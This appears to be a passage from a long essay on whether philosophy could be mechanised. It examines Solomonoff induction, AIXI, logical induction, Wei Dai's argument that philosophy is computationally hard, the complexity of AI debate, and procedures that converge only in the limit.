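Hutter adds that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". This seems to exclude most of philosophy, where making a question precise is often most of the work. But the theorem would apply to the imaginary method for ethics that scores every combination of a hundred principles, because that method is a formal specification. Anyone who had it could look for a faster program and try to prove that the two always agree. With such a proof, the faster program would be exactly as trustworthy as the slow one, which comparing them on small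 cases could not establish. So a correct procedure that nobody can run would still specify what a usable one has to compute.

### Solomonoff induction

Levin and Hutter deal with questions that have a precise form and a settled answer. Ray Solomonoff's theory, published in 1964, is about inferring unobserved cases from observed ones.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example of why that step is hard to justify. A function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns numbers in the same range. We have seen it return 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and the same number of them return each of the 19 possible values for 0. The observations support 0 over the other values only if we already prefer some functions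 to others. Past success with such preferences doesn't justify them either, because expecting that success to continue is another step of the same kind.

Solomonoff's preference is for short programs. Imagine feeding a computer a program made of coin flips. The initial probability of a sequence of bits $x$ is the chance that the computer's output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-l(p)},$$

where the sum covers the programs whose output begins with $x$, leaving out any that merely add bits to a program already counted. After seeing $x$, Solomonoff's predictor gives the next bit a probability of $M(x1)/M(x)$ of being 1.

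The main theorem compares Solomonoff's mixture with any rival predictor that a computer could run. A prediction is commonly scored by its loss, the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to what actually happened, so random guessing on binary data loses one bit per prediction. A rival whose program is $l$ bits long has a weight of about $2^{-l}$ in the mixture, so the mixture gives every sequence at least about $2^{-l}$ times the probability that the rival gives it. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most about $l$ bits above the rival's, on any sequence of any length. A 1,000-bit rival can get ahead by at most about 1,000 bits in total. The same weighting slows Levin's search by a factor of $10^{301}$, but it adds little loss here because the theorem counts lost accuracy and ignores computing time.

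No computer can run this predictor exactly, whatever its budget. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also build a sequence bit by bit, each time choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of no more than 50%. The predictor never learns to predict this sequence, so a predictor that eventually succeeds on every computable sequence can't itself be computable. Solomonoff's is computable only in the limit, which means a computer can produce estimates that converge to the right probabilities, without necessarily showing when they are close.

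The usual approximation limits the length and running time of the programs in the mixture. Brute force then takes up to $t \cdot 2^l$ steps for programs of up to $l$ bits that run for $t$ steps each, which is again infeasible at 1,000 bits. Neural networks may be an approximation that needs less computation. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues suggest in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that training a very large network to predict text can be seen as a version of Solomonoff's method with limited resources. Ebtekar and colleagues think there is evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate the method.

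Sterkenburg thinks this claim is close to empty. Solomonoff's probabilities depend on which universal programming language we use to measure length, and for any prediction method, we can choose a language and limits that make it count as an approximation. Every computable approximation also loses the original's one special property, its success on all computable sequences. So advice to approximate Solomonoff's method amounts to little more than advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible.

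Ebtekar and colleagues answer the point about language by measuring a program's length given all the information we already have. A method can then beat theirs only so far as its code contains extra information about the data. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, but it leaves open which of the approximations we can run are good ones. Li and Teng (2026) partly answer this in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If an approximation stays within a fixed distance of the ideal, its total expected error remains finite, and the extra error is small when averaged over all environments, weighted by their initial probability. In environments to which the ideal gives a low initial probability, however, the approximation can be much worse. A usable imitation of an ideal philosopher might likewise do well on ordinary questions but badly on strange ones.

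### AIXI and its time-bounded version

In 2000 Hutter extended Solomonoff's predictor to an agent that acts, which he called AIXI. At each moment AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler environments more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though other agents can do better in particular environments.

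AIXI isn't computable, but Hutter also described a version that is. It does at least as well as any other agent limited to time $t$ and size $l$, but needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps. For agents of 1,000 bits, that is about $10^{301}$ times $t$. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues published an approximation that needs far less computation because it samples possible futures and considers only a narrow class of environments. It learned to play simple games, including a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. Genewein and colleagues say that a practical algorithm that scales up "remains elusive".

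The initial weights cause more trouble for an agent than for a predictor, because an agent's own choices determine what it observes. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some initial weights prevent AIXI from ever learning to act well. For example, AIXI might start by giving a high probability to worlds in which trying anything new leads to permanent disaster. It would then never try anything new, so even with unlimited computing power it would never find out that it was wrong.

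### Logical induction

Solomonoff induction and AIXI have unlimited time to work out the consequences of each hypothesis. People thinking about philosophy or mathematics are usually uncertain about those consequences, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of $\pi$ is 7, for example, that fact follows logically from anything, including $1+1=2$. The laws of probability require us to be at least as confident of a claim as of anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$ before calculating it.

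In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues replaced these laws with a weaker requirement. They treat each statement in a formal language as a share worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probabilities as the prices of these shares. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited loss.

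Their algorithm meets this requirement. On day $n$ it takes the first $n$ strategies from a list of all polynomial-time strategies, limits each to a budget, and combines them into a single trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars that day, whichever statements turn out to be true. The trader's total gain is therefore at most a dollar, so no strategy on the list can make unlimited profits.

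Garrabrant and colleagues prove from this that the prices settle over time and are logically consistent in the limit. The prices also reflect patterns long before the proofs are found. For instance, if the late digits of $\pi$ are as hard to predict as they look, the price of "the $n$th digit of $\pi$ is a 7" approaches ten cents as $n$ grows.

The algorithm is computable, unlike Solomonoff's predictor, but its designers call it "ultimately impractical". They don't give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists strategies and prices. To test a single set of prices, the algorithm as described checks every combination of truth values for the statements the trader has bought or sold, and a hundred statements have $2^{100}$ combinations. Better engineering could reduce some of this computation. But no computable function bounds how long it takes for the price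 of a provable statement to get close to a dollar. With such a bound, we could work out which statements are provable, and the halting problem rules that out.

Logical induction is the closest of these ideals to what philosophers do, since it forms reasonable opinions while the arguments are unfinished. But its probabilities are market prices, which improve because proofs keep arriving and traders profit from them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) describes the basic idea as a prediction market that pays out when a theorem prover settles a statement, and notes that the full framework also gives probabilities to unprovable statements. A market in philosophical claims would rarely pay out, so traders with bad philosophical judgement would seldom lose money.

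### Philosophy has no comparable ideal

Dai compared philosophy with science and mathematics in a comment under *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*. Dai considers Solomonoff induction a formalisation of science, and logic and set theory a formalisation of mathematics. Both are very far from perfect, but Dai says there is "nothing even remotely like them for philosophy". Dai thinks this is because we understand the nature of science and mathematics much better, and that it is one reason people make faster progress in those fields and can more easily build AI that is good at them.

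The post is about the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that philosophy has no special method and differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If so, AI systems that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy too. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right. A follower of Williamson could reply to Dai that Solomonoff's preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence already covers philosophy. But Solomonoff's predictor only predicts observations. With enough data it would become very good at predicting what philosophers write, including their mistakes. Yet two theories of what makes an act wrong can lead us to expect exactly the same observations, and then no amount of data will support one over the other.

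*Try to solve metaphilosophy*, a short post that credits the idea to Dai, observes that models like AIXI capture much of human reasoning and action but not our inclination to ask what reasoning really is. AIXI also takes its reward as given, so it does not evaluate whether the reward is worth pursuing.

Dai's two examples, logic and Solomonoff induction, also differ greatly. Logic lets a computer check proofs with little computation. Solomonoff induction provides no such check on whether a scientist reasoned well, and as Sterkenburg's objections show, people dispute whether it formalises science at all. So a philosophical counterpart to logic would be far more useful than one to Solomonoff induction.

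### What ideals that cannot be run are good for

Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which sets limits on what any engine can do but doesn't explain how to build one. AIXI sets similar limits for agents. Hutter and Shane Legg used it to define a measure of intelligence, an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure, which isn't computable either.

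These ideals have also helped researchers find mistakes in their own assumptions. AIXI considers only computable environments but isn't computable itself, so it can't consider a world that contains AIXI. This defect would have been harder to notice in a vaguer description of good reasoning. Theorists have since developed versions that can reason about themselves and others like them.

They have been much less useful for building things. Genewein and colleagues concede that Universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, has not been the main driver of modern AI. Engineers could do without it because they could tell whether a predictor was improving by comparing its predictions with what happened.

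Philosophers mostly lack that kind of feedback, which is a reason to think an ideal would be more useful to them. They could use it as a specification, as with Hutter's algorithm, and prove that methods that need less computation agree with it. They could also run it on small enough questions to see which side of an old dispute was right. Even a proof that the ideal is uncomputable would help by showing, as Putnam's argument did, which combinations of demands no method can meet.

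But the lack of feedback would also make the arbitrary parts of the ideal more dangerous. Two people who start with different programming languages for Solomonoff induction can disagree widely at first, but their predictions will almost certainly converge if a computable process generates their data. A philosophical ideal might contain a similar arbitrary choice, such as which intuitions to start from or how much simplicity should count. Without data to reduce the difference, two groups could each follow their own version perfectly and disagree forever.

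## The argument that philosophy is computationally hard

Hutter could work out how much computation his algorithm needs because he had written it down. Nobody can do that for a method for solving philosophy, but Wei Dai argues that such a method would probably need a lot of computation whatever its details. His argument takes only a few sentences of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* and is roughly as follows.

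1. Philosophy may be a fully general method for solving problems. At least, we don't seem to have any reason to think it isn't.
2. If so, philosophy can solve every problem in a very large class.
3. A method that can solve every problem in a class has a complexity at least as high as that of the hardest problem in the class.
4. So philosophy probably has a "high computational complexity class", no matter how we measure complexity.

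The quotation marks are Dai's, and complexity theorists do not use some of the measures on the list. The list includes time, memory and a problem's place in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. It also includes how long a particular person, group or civilisation would take to solve a problem, and how many rounds of debate would be enough.

Dai does not conclude that a known procedure for philosophy could be infeasible. That conclusion requires three more claims.

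5. A metaphilosophical procedure would have to solve the same large class of problems, so its execution cost would be just as high in the worst case.
6. Some of the questions we want it to answer are among the costly ones.
7. Their cost is more than our budget.

Claim 5 follows if the procedure covers everything philosophy does, though many people would settle for one that only answered questions in ethics. Claims 6 and 7 are about the particular questions philosophers ask, which Dai's four steps don't mention. Dai does point out that humanity has worked on some of these questions for thousands of years without reaching final solutions. But that is evidence about our current method, and a better one might be much faster.

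### What makes philosophy general

Anyone who can follow written instructions and has unlimited paper and time can do whatever a computer can. In this sense philosophers have a general method for solving problems, but so do accountants, and nobody concludes that accountancy is computationally hard. Dai needs a sense of "general" that applies to philosophers but not to accountants. The most likely one is that philosophers can start on a question for which nobody has a method, while accountants need somebody to give them one. This fits Dai's starting point, that philosophy is what we do with questions that are confusing or for which we have no other established methodology.

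We normally find a procedure once and then only execute it each time we use it. But if this is what philosophy does, a metaphilosophical procedure would have to find a method for each new kind of question while it runs, much as Levin's search does. The computation needed to find all those methods would then be part of the computation needed to run the procedure. This is a better reason to expect it to need a lot of computation than the bare fact that philosophers can think about anything.

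One commenter under Dai's post denies that philosophy solves problems at all. The commenter says philosophers are good at asking questions, and at narrowing a big question to a part that a science can work on, but "absolutely suck at finding answers". One of the commenter's examples is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen red. The story raises a good question about whether she learns anything when she first sees it, but no proposed answer has come close to satisfying the commenter.

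If philosophers only divide questions into parts for scientists to answer, their share of the work might need little computation. This would resemble a reduction in complexity theory, which quickly turns one problem into another without solving it. But the scientists would still have to solve the resulting problems, and anyone who wants to know whether Mary learns something would have to wait for both steps. Dai's argument would then apply to philosophy and the sciences together.

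The commenter is also too harsh about philosophers' record. Another commenter replied that philosophers propose answers all the time, usually just after finding a flaw in someone else's, but can't convince each other. This commenter also says philosophers accepted for 2,300 years that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples. That history is probably too simple, but the counterexamples are very easy to follow. Someone who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier has a justified true belief, but most people wouldn't call it knowledge. So at least some philosophical results are like solutions to hard problems in NP, slow to find but quick to check.

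### Worst cases and the questions people ask

Dai's third step is correct about the worst case. A method that solves both easy and hard problems must sometimes take as long as the hard ones need, but it needn't take that long on the easy ones. A laptop can run a program for perfect chess on a board of any size. Aaronson notes that, if there is no limit on the length of the game, this problem is among the hardest that computers can solve in exponential time, and theorists have proved that such problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. Yet the same laptop adds two numbers almost instantly. So even if philosophers can solve some problems that require an enormous amount of computation, the question of free will might not be one of them.

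Dai's definition of philosophy suggests a reply. If philosophy consists of the questions for which we have no established method, then a question stops being philosophical once it becomes easy, and philosophers are left with the ones nobody has been able to answer. In mathematics, selection may work the other way. Aaronson wonders whether mathematicians favour problems with special structure that makes them easier, which would help explain how they have proved so much when finding proofs seems intractable in general.

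But a question can go unanswered for centuries because a method is hard to find, and the method may be quick to run once found. The truth table, for example, is a complete method for deciding whether a conclusion follows from premises built out of simple statements with "and", "or" and "not". The commenter who thinks philosophers can't find answers counts it among the exceptions. With three simple statements the table has eight rows, which a student can fill in within a minute. With a hundred statements it has $2^{100}$ rows. So philosophers already have a correct procedure that is infeasible on large questions, and this has caused them little trouble because the arguments they want to test are mostly short.

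Complexity theorists also study how hard problems are on average. Almost all of them believe that some problems in NP are hard on typical inputs as well as on the worst ones, and modern cryptography depends on this. For a few problems, such as the discrete logarithm used in some ciphers, they have proved that random cases are as hard as the hardest. When Aaronson wrote, nobody knew whether this was true of any NP-complete problem. To apply such results to philosophy, we would need to say how likely each philosophical question is to come up. Aaronson finds it hard to say what "the types of instances that normally arise in practice" means even for well-defined problems, and nobody has tried to say what it means for philosophy.

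### A finite list of questions

Complexity theory is about how the resources needed to answer questions grow over an infinite family of them, but philosophers have only ever asked finitely many. Critics make the same complaint about complexity theory in general. As Aaronson states it, a claim about what happens as $n$ goes to infinity need not imply anything about the values of $n$ that people care about.

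Stockmeyer and Meyer address this complaint in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*. They point out that a machine can decide any finite set of questions almost as fast as it can read them if it has a table of the answers built in, so they count the machine's size as well as its running time. To find a natural problem that would be infeasible at a modest length, they chose a logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. Other logicians had already found a procedure that decides whether any sentence in such a language is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that a circuit that does this correctly for sentences of up to 610 symbols must contain more than $10^{125}$ gates, which would not fit in the known universe even if each gate were the size of a proton. At 614 symbols, the same bound holds even for circuits that are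 right only two-thirds of the time.

The proof dates from 1974 and doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture. It is the clearest proof that we can know a procedure for solving a problem and still be unable to run it in practice, even on instances short enough to fit on a postcard.

It doesn't fully answer the objection about philosophy. The language has 63 symbols, so there are more than $10^{1097}$ strings of 610 symbols, and the table of answers would be enormous, but the table for a short fixed list of philosophical questions would be tiny. All the difficulty is in finding the answers, so Levin's measure of the difficulty of a single question is more appropriate than a complexity class.

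Philosophy looks more like a large family of questions if we include its applications. People want to know what they ought to do in situations that nobody has met before. There are too many possible moral questions of 610 characters for any table to hold the answers, so we would need a compact method to work them out. In principle, every such method could be infeasible to run. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that every compact method is infeasible for their logic, but nobody has proved anything like it for ethics.

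### No known hard problem reduces to philosophy

The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to reduce another hard problem to it. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity written two years before it appeared, compares this with weaker evidence. The post notes that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, but it gives more weight to the fact that such an algorithm would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. By contrast, 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers on a list of $n$ numbers add up to zero. A known method takes about $n^2$ steps, and researchers widely believed that nobody could do substantially better. Fifteen to twenty other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, but no theorem connects it to a class as broad as NP.

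The evidence that philosophy is hard is mostly of the weaker kind, which can fail badly. For example, the exponential time hypothesis was disproved this October. Computational Complexity explains that researchers studied the hypothesis because many other hardness results followed from it, including one about finding large groups of mutual friends. All those results have lost their support.

One might reply that the argument needs no clever reduction, because philosophers who could solve any problem could also solve 3-SAT and chess on enormous boards, which would make philosophy at least as hard as those problems. This is valid, and the chess version doesn't assume that P ≠ NP, because the result about chess is a theorem. But it only shows that philosophers would struggle with 3-SAT and giant chessboards. To show that they must struggle with free will or the nature of value, someone would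 have to describe those questions precisely enough to build a hard problem into them.

Theorists have proved that some formal versions of philosophical methods are computationally hard, but a hard method might only be a bad way to answer an easy question. In his advice to critics of complexity theory, Aaronson says he thinks a complexity argument with known gaps can still be used to make people say which step they reject. Someone who expects a usable procedure for philosophy should say whether philosophy covers a narrower class of problems than Dai thinks, or whether the questions we care about are easy cases within a hard class. The second answer is more promising, since nobody has shown that those questions are hard cases.

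### Rounds of debate

Dai also compares philosophy with an endless debate, in which people propose ideas, arguments, counterarguments and counter-counterarguments. Mathematics resembles NP because a proof can settle any debate, although in practice people may need a couple more rounds to find and fix mistakes. But Dai says that potentially no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle all philosophical problems.

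Computers have sharpened the contrast, because they can now check a mathematical proof before any human can follow it. No philosopher has ever been able to settle an argument that way. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October, came with a certificate in Lean, so a computer had checked it. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently nobody had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, told him that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

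*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a precise account of what extra rounds of debate add. It proposes training two AI systems to argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In one example, the question is "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge might choose Bali after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four.

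The analysis replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm $H$ and assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice makes the statements marked ∃ ("there is") because she needs only one that works. Bob makes those marked ∀ ("for every") because Alice's case must hold whatever he says. Each statement must be short compared with the time the judge has.

| Statements | Form of the claim | Class | Example |
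|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $H(q)$ | P | The judge can tell unaided |
| 1 | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP | This statement has a short proof |
| 2 | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$ | Some definition of knowledge has no counterexample |
| 3 | $\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z\, H(q,x,y,z)$ | $\Sigma_3\mathsf{P}$ | Some definition has an answer to every apparent counterexample |
| Grows as a polynomial in the length of $q$ | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\ldots)$ | PSPACE | The first player can win a board game with a limited number of moves |

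The classes with a fixed number of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy, and each added statement takes us up one level. Gettier cases like the stopped clock belong to a debate with two statements, but only if everybody agrees that they are counterexamples. If some philosophers say the person with the stopped clock does have knowledge, we need a third statement to defend the definition, and perhaps a fourth to attack the defence.

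A debate can be short even when the full reason for the answer is enormous, because it follows only one path through all the possible arguments. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below $2^{100}$. Nobody could check this by testing about $10^{30}$ numbers. Instead, Alice has to say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

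Nobody has proved that the levels of the hierarchy are different. If P = NP, they are all the same as P, because the judge could work out the best statements alone. Aaronson is 96% confident that P ≠ NP. He was 97% confident until the exponential time hypothesis was refuted, when he lowered his estimate to 95%, and he raised it by one point after VP ≠ VNP was proved.

"No fixed number of rounds" is also a weaker claim than it may sound, because every philosophical question could have a last round, so long as no single number covers them all. If the number of rounds grows as a polynomial in the length of the question, a debate can still settle everything in PSPACE. Chess on large boards is in PSPACE if the number of moves has a polynomial limit, but without that limit it is one of the hardest problems in exponential time, which theorists believe is a larger class than PSPACE. Dai makes an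 even stronger claim by comparing philosophy to a machine that never signals that it has finished revising its answer.

But philosophy has no agreed place on this ladder, because nobody has supplied $H$. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes only an analogy, and say it is an empirical question whether lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Their theorem also needs a judge who is always right about the final position. A commenter under Dai's post argues that philosophy lacks a quick way to check arguments, and calls it "weakly verifiable argumentation". Checking one step of a mathematical proof takes a small, constant amount of time, but in philosophy somebody may later find an argument against any step, and then an argument against that argument, so philosophers can only predict which arguments will hold up. The commenter thinks philosophy might turn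 out to rest on axioms that we lack the computing power to find, in which case it would become part of mathematics.

Even where a judge exists, a debate with many rounds needn't take the judge much work. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits of a debate the judge must read. Suppose the question is what a circuit with a billion gates outputs. Alice writes down the value at every gate, and Bob either accepts this or points to one gate where she went wrong. The judge reads about 30 bits to see which gate Bob means, then three more for its output and two inputs. The paper proves that the number of bits the judge must read grows only as the logarithm of the question's length for every problem that efficient debates can decide, including all of PSPACE.

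Very hard problems take little work by this measure, so a general method need not look demanding by every measure. The debaters still do a lot of work, since the proof assumes that they are all-powerful and Alice's transcript may be very long. The method also works only because nobody disputes what a single gate should output. If philosophers could break their arguments into steps that uncontroversial, they could probably settle most of those arguments already.

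### When a faster method pays for itself

Because philosophy is slow, Dai suggests using it on "meta problems", which involve finding faster ways to handle whole classes of questions. Dai thinks philosophers have done this before. They once tried to answer scientific questions one at a time, and later worked on scientific method instead. Similarly, they worked on logic for mathematical questions and decision theory for decisions. Metaphilosophy would apply the same approach to philosophy itself.

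Whether it is worthwhile depends on a simple sum. Let $s$ be the cost of answering one question with the slow method, $f$ the cost with a faster one, and $F$ the cost of finding the faster one. For $N$ questions, the slow method costs $Ns$ and the faster one costs $F + Nf$, so the faster one is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{F}{s-f}.$$

If $F = 1{,}000$, $s = 100$ and $f = 10$, the right-hand side is about 11.1. The slow method takes slightly less computation for 11 questions (1,100 against 1,110), but more for 12 (1,200 against 1,120) and five times as much for a hundred (10,000 against 2,000).

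Science had a huge number of questions. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* argues that physicists mostly don't need to do philosophy, because the philosophical work that created their field already set its boundaries. Every physicist since has saved that effort. If philosophy has only a hundred questions, the saving is at most $100 \times 90 = 9{,}000$ with these figures, and a faster method that takes more effort than that to find isn't worth looking for just to save effort.

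The sum assumes that we have enough resources for all of this. Someone with 1,005 units could find the faster method but couldn't answer a single question with it, since finding it and using it once takes 1,010. Someone who can use only 50 units on any question gets nothing from the slow method, and would gain from a faster one however few questions there were, if somebody else had already found it.

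The search might also fail. If spending $F$ produces a faster method with probability $p$, the expected saving is $pN(s-f)$, so we need $N > F/(p(s-f))$. A one-in-ten chance of success raises the threshold from 12 questions to 112. Dai describes work on metaphilosophy as having a small chance of a high return, and adds that even failure would provide some evidence that the problem is hard, which might help persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress.

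Several commenters doubted that $F$ would be small. One compared the plan to working on metamathematics because you can't understand mathematics. Another argued that to be confident that some computation would solve a hard philosophical problem, we would already have to know a lot about that problem. This commenter also noted that automating a skill tends to be harder than exercising it. For example, programming a robot to walk is harder than walking.

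Dai replied that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than one member of it. For example, someone could program an AI with a good decision theory, and the AI could then solve a complex decision problem that its programmer barely understands. Dai also thinks the comparison with walking is inconclusive, because humans already know how to do philosophy and are just very slow at it. The decision theory example is good, but it requires philosophers to have found a good decision theory first, and they found the ones we have by arguing about particular decisions.

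The commenter who raised the walking robot also described how metaphilosophy might succeed. A community of philosophers makes great progress on many separate problems and notices that a few techniques produce most of the solutions, perhaps by translating each problem into a standard form. They then find reasons to believe that these techniques will work on new problems too. In this story, much of the effort of finding the faster method goes into answering questions slowly. If the philosophers had to answer fifty questions at 100 units of effort each before they could see the pattern, they would have spent 5,000 units, but they would also have fifty answers. Only the effort beyond that would count towards $F$.

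## Procedures that reach the right answer without showing when

If philosophy is an endless debate, it would help to know when the answer had changed for the last time. Someone can have a procedure and the resources to run every step of it, and still get little use from it because they can't tell when its answer is final.

Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* described procedures like this. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a family of problems in the limit if, for each problem, it eventually settles on a correct guess and never changes it. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, relaxed the ordinary idea of a decision procedure in two ways. The machine may change its answer any finite number of times, and nobody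 has to be able to tell whether it has finished. People who always accept its latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and then be right forever, but they can never be sure that they have reached that point.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this idea into a type of machine. In theoretical work on programs that run forever, a machine usually can't change what it has already printed. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber added instructions for editing earlier output and called this a general Turing machine. It may run forever, but it still computes a result if it changes each part of its output only a finite number of times.

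### The halting problem in the limit

No algorithm can always determine whether a program will stop, but a general Turing machine can solve this problem in the limit. It prints "runs forever", simulates the program step by step, and changes its answer to "stops" if the program stops. The machine changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always correct.

Three programs test combinations of whole numbers in order of size. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that searches like these would never find anything. The times assume a billion combinations a second.

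| The program searches for | What happens |
|---|---|
| A cube that is the sum of two cubes | It runs forever |
| A fourth power that is the sum of three fourth powers | It stops after about 42,000 years |
| A fifth power that is the sum of four fifth powers | It stops after about half a second |

The fifth-power search ends at $27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$, which Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found in 1966. After a year, the machine's answer is "runs forever" for both cubes and fourth powers. This is correct for cubes and wrong for fourth powers, but the output is the same in both cases.

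No computable rule gives, for every program, a number of steps after which the machine's answer is final. If one did, we could run the machine for that many steps and report its answer, which would be an algorithm for the halting problem, and no such algorithm exists. The same argument excludes rules that overestimate the wait, even by a factor of a trillion.

The missing information can be small. Suppose we want to know which of a thousand programs stop. Ten bits are enough to tell us exactly how many do. We could then run them all side by side until that many had stopped, and we would know that the rest run forever.

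People can also learn that an answer is final by some other method. For example, we know that the search for cubes will never end because Euler found an argument, later completed, that no such cubes exist. So although the machine doesn't indicate when its answer is final, someone who understands the particular question may be able to tell.

### How many times an answer can change

Putnam also considered machines that never change their answer more than $k$ times, where $k$ is the same for every question. For the halting problem, $k$ is 1. If we know $k$ and the machine has changed its answer $k$ times, its current answer is final. Dai suggests that no fixed number of rounds of debate settles every philosophical question, which is similar to saying that philosophy has no such $k$.

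Finding the length of the shortest program that prints a given text is a problem with no fixed $k$. A machine can start with a program that quotes the text, run all shorter programs side by side, and lower its estimate whenever it finds a shorter one that prints the text. It might revise the estimate about a thousand times for a text of 1,000 bits, and more often for longer texts. In general nobody can tell when the estimate has stopped falling, but every estimate is a correct upper limit, since a program of that length does print the text. A procedure can therefore provide useful information at every stage without signalling when it has finished.

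### Slow, open-ended and unreliable procedures

A procedure can be merely slow. Gödel's search through all proofs of up to 1,000 symbols would take far too long, but we can calculate how long, and once the search finished, its answer would be correct. Faster computers or a better algorithm would help.

A procedure can instead take an unknown amount of time. If a statement has a proof, a search through proofs of every length will eventually find it, but there is no general way to compute in advance how long that will take. When the search succeeds, we know it has, because we can check the proof.

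We are worse off when we have to rely on a current answer without knowing how reliable it is. The halting machine's answer "runs forever" is an example. Waiting longer may never make it certain, and the machine gives no estimate of how often such answers turn out to be wrong.

A procedure can avoid this last trouble even if it never reaches a final answer. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, discusses a problem C. S. Peirce studied, estimating the proportion of white balls in an urn by drawing balls at random and putting each one back. The estimate may keep changing forever. But after 1,000 draws it will be within about three percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time, and after 4,000 draws within about one and a half. We can stop whenever we like and know how far to trust the result, so we don't need a signal that the estimate is final.

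### Is philosophy like a general Turing machine?

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai says that philosophy seems a lot like Schmidhuber's machine. People keep changing their minds, or adjusting their degrees of belief, in response to an endless stream of arguments, and "you never really know when you've arrived at a correct answer". Dai says that if such a machine were our only way to solve some very important problems, we would try to find out how it works and make copies, and if we couldn't, we would put layers of protection around it so that it could keep running.

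A commenter under the post suggested that, without such a signal, we could build better and better models of philosophical reasoning and become more confident if they kept agreeing with one another as they improved. Dai replied that the models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that we wouldn't test because we hadn't realised they exist. The fourth-power search supports Dai's caution, because its answer would stay the same for 42,000 years and still be wrong. Agreement among several models is better evidence than one model's unchanging answer, but only if the models don't share the same mistakes.

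A philosopher can avoid claiming a final answer by giving a theory a credence, such as 70%. If about 70% of the claims the philosopher gave that credence turned out to be true, we would know how far to trust them, as with the urn. But we can only check this on questions that have been settled some other way, and philosophers have few of those.

According to *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), a theorem of standard probability theory implies that people who update their credences by Bayes' rule assign probability one to learning the truth about any hypothesis concerning an infinite series of coin flips. The philosopher Gordon Belot objects that this is immodest. That probability is also only the person's own estimate. Someone who starts out certain that a biased coin is fair will never change their mind, and will be certain throughout that they have the truth. Likewise, philosophers'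 confidence that reflection will lead them to the right answer isn't independent evidence that it will.

Some philosophical questions do seem closed, but this is consistent with Dai's comparison, because the halting machine's answer "stops" is also final. In 1902 Bertrand Russell showed that the logical system on which Gottlob Frege had tried to base arithmetic contained a contradiction, and nobody expects that result to be reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) has terms for the difference between final and revisable answers. A hypothesis is refutable if, whenever it is false, we will eventually observe something that rules it out. It is verifiable if, whenever it is true, we will eventually observe something that establishes it. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, and so is "this program runs forever". Many of the results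 that philosophers treat as closed are refutations, like Russell's, so Dai's "never" is too strong.

### Whether philosophical opinion converges

A bigger difficulty is that a general Turing machine that solves a problem converges on the right answer by definition, but philosophers might go back and forth forever or all settle on a mistake.

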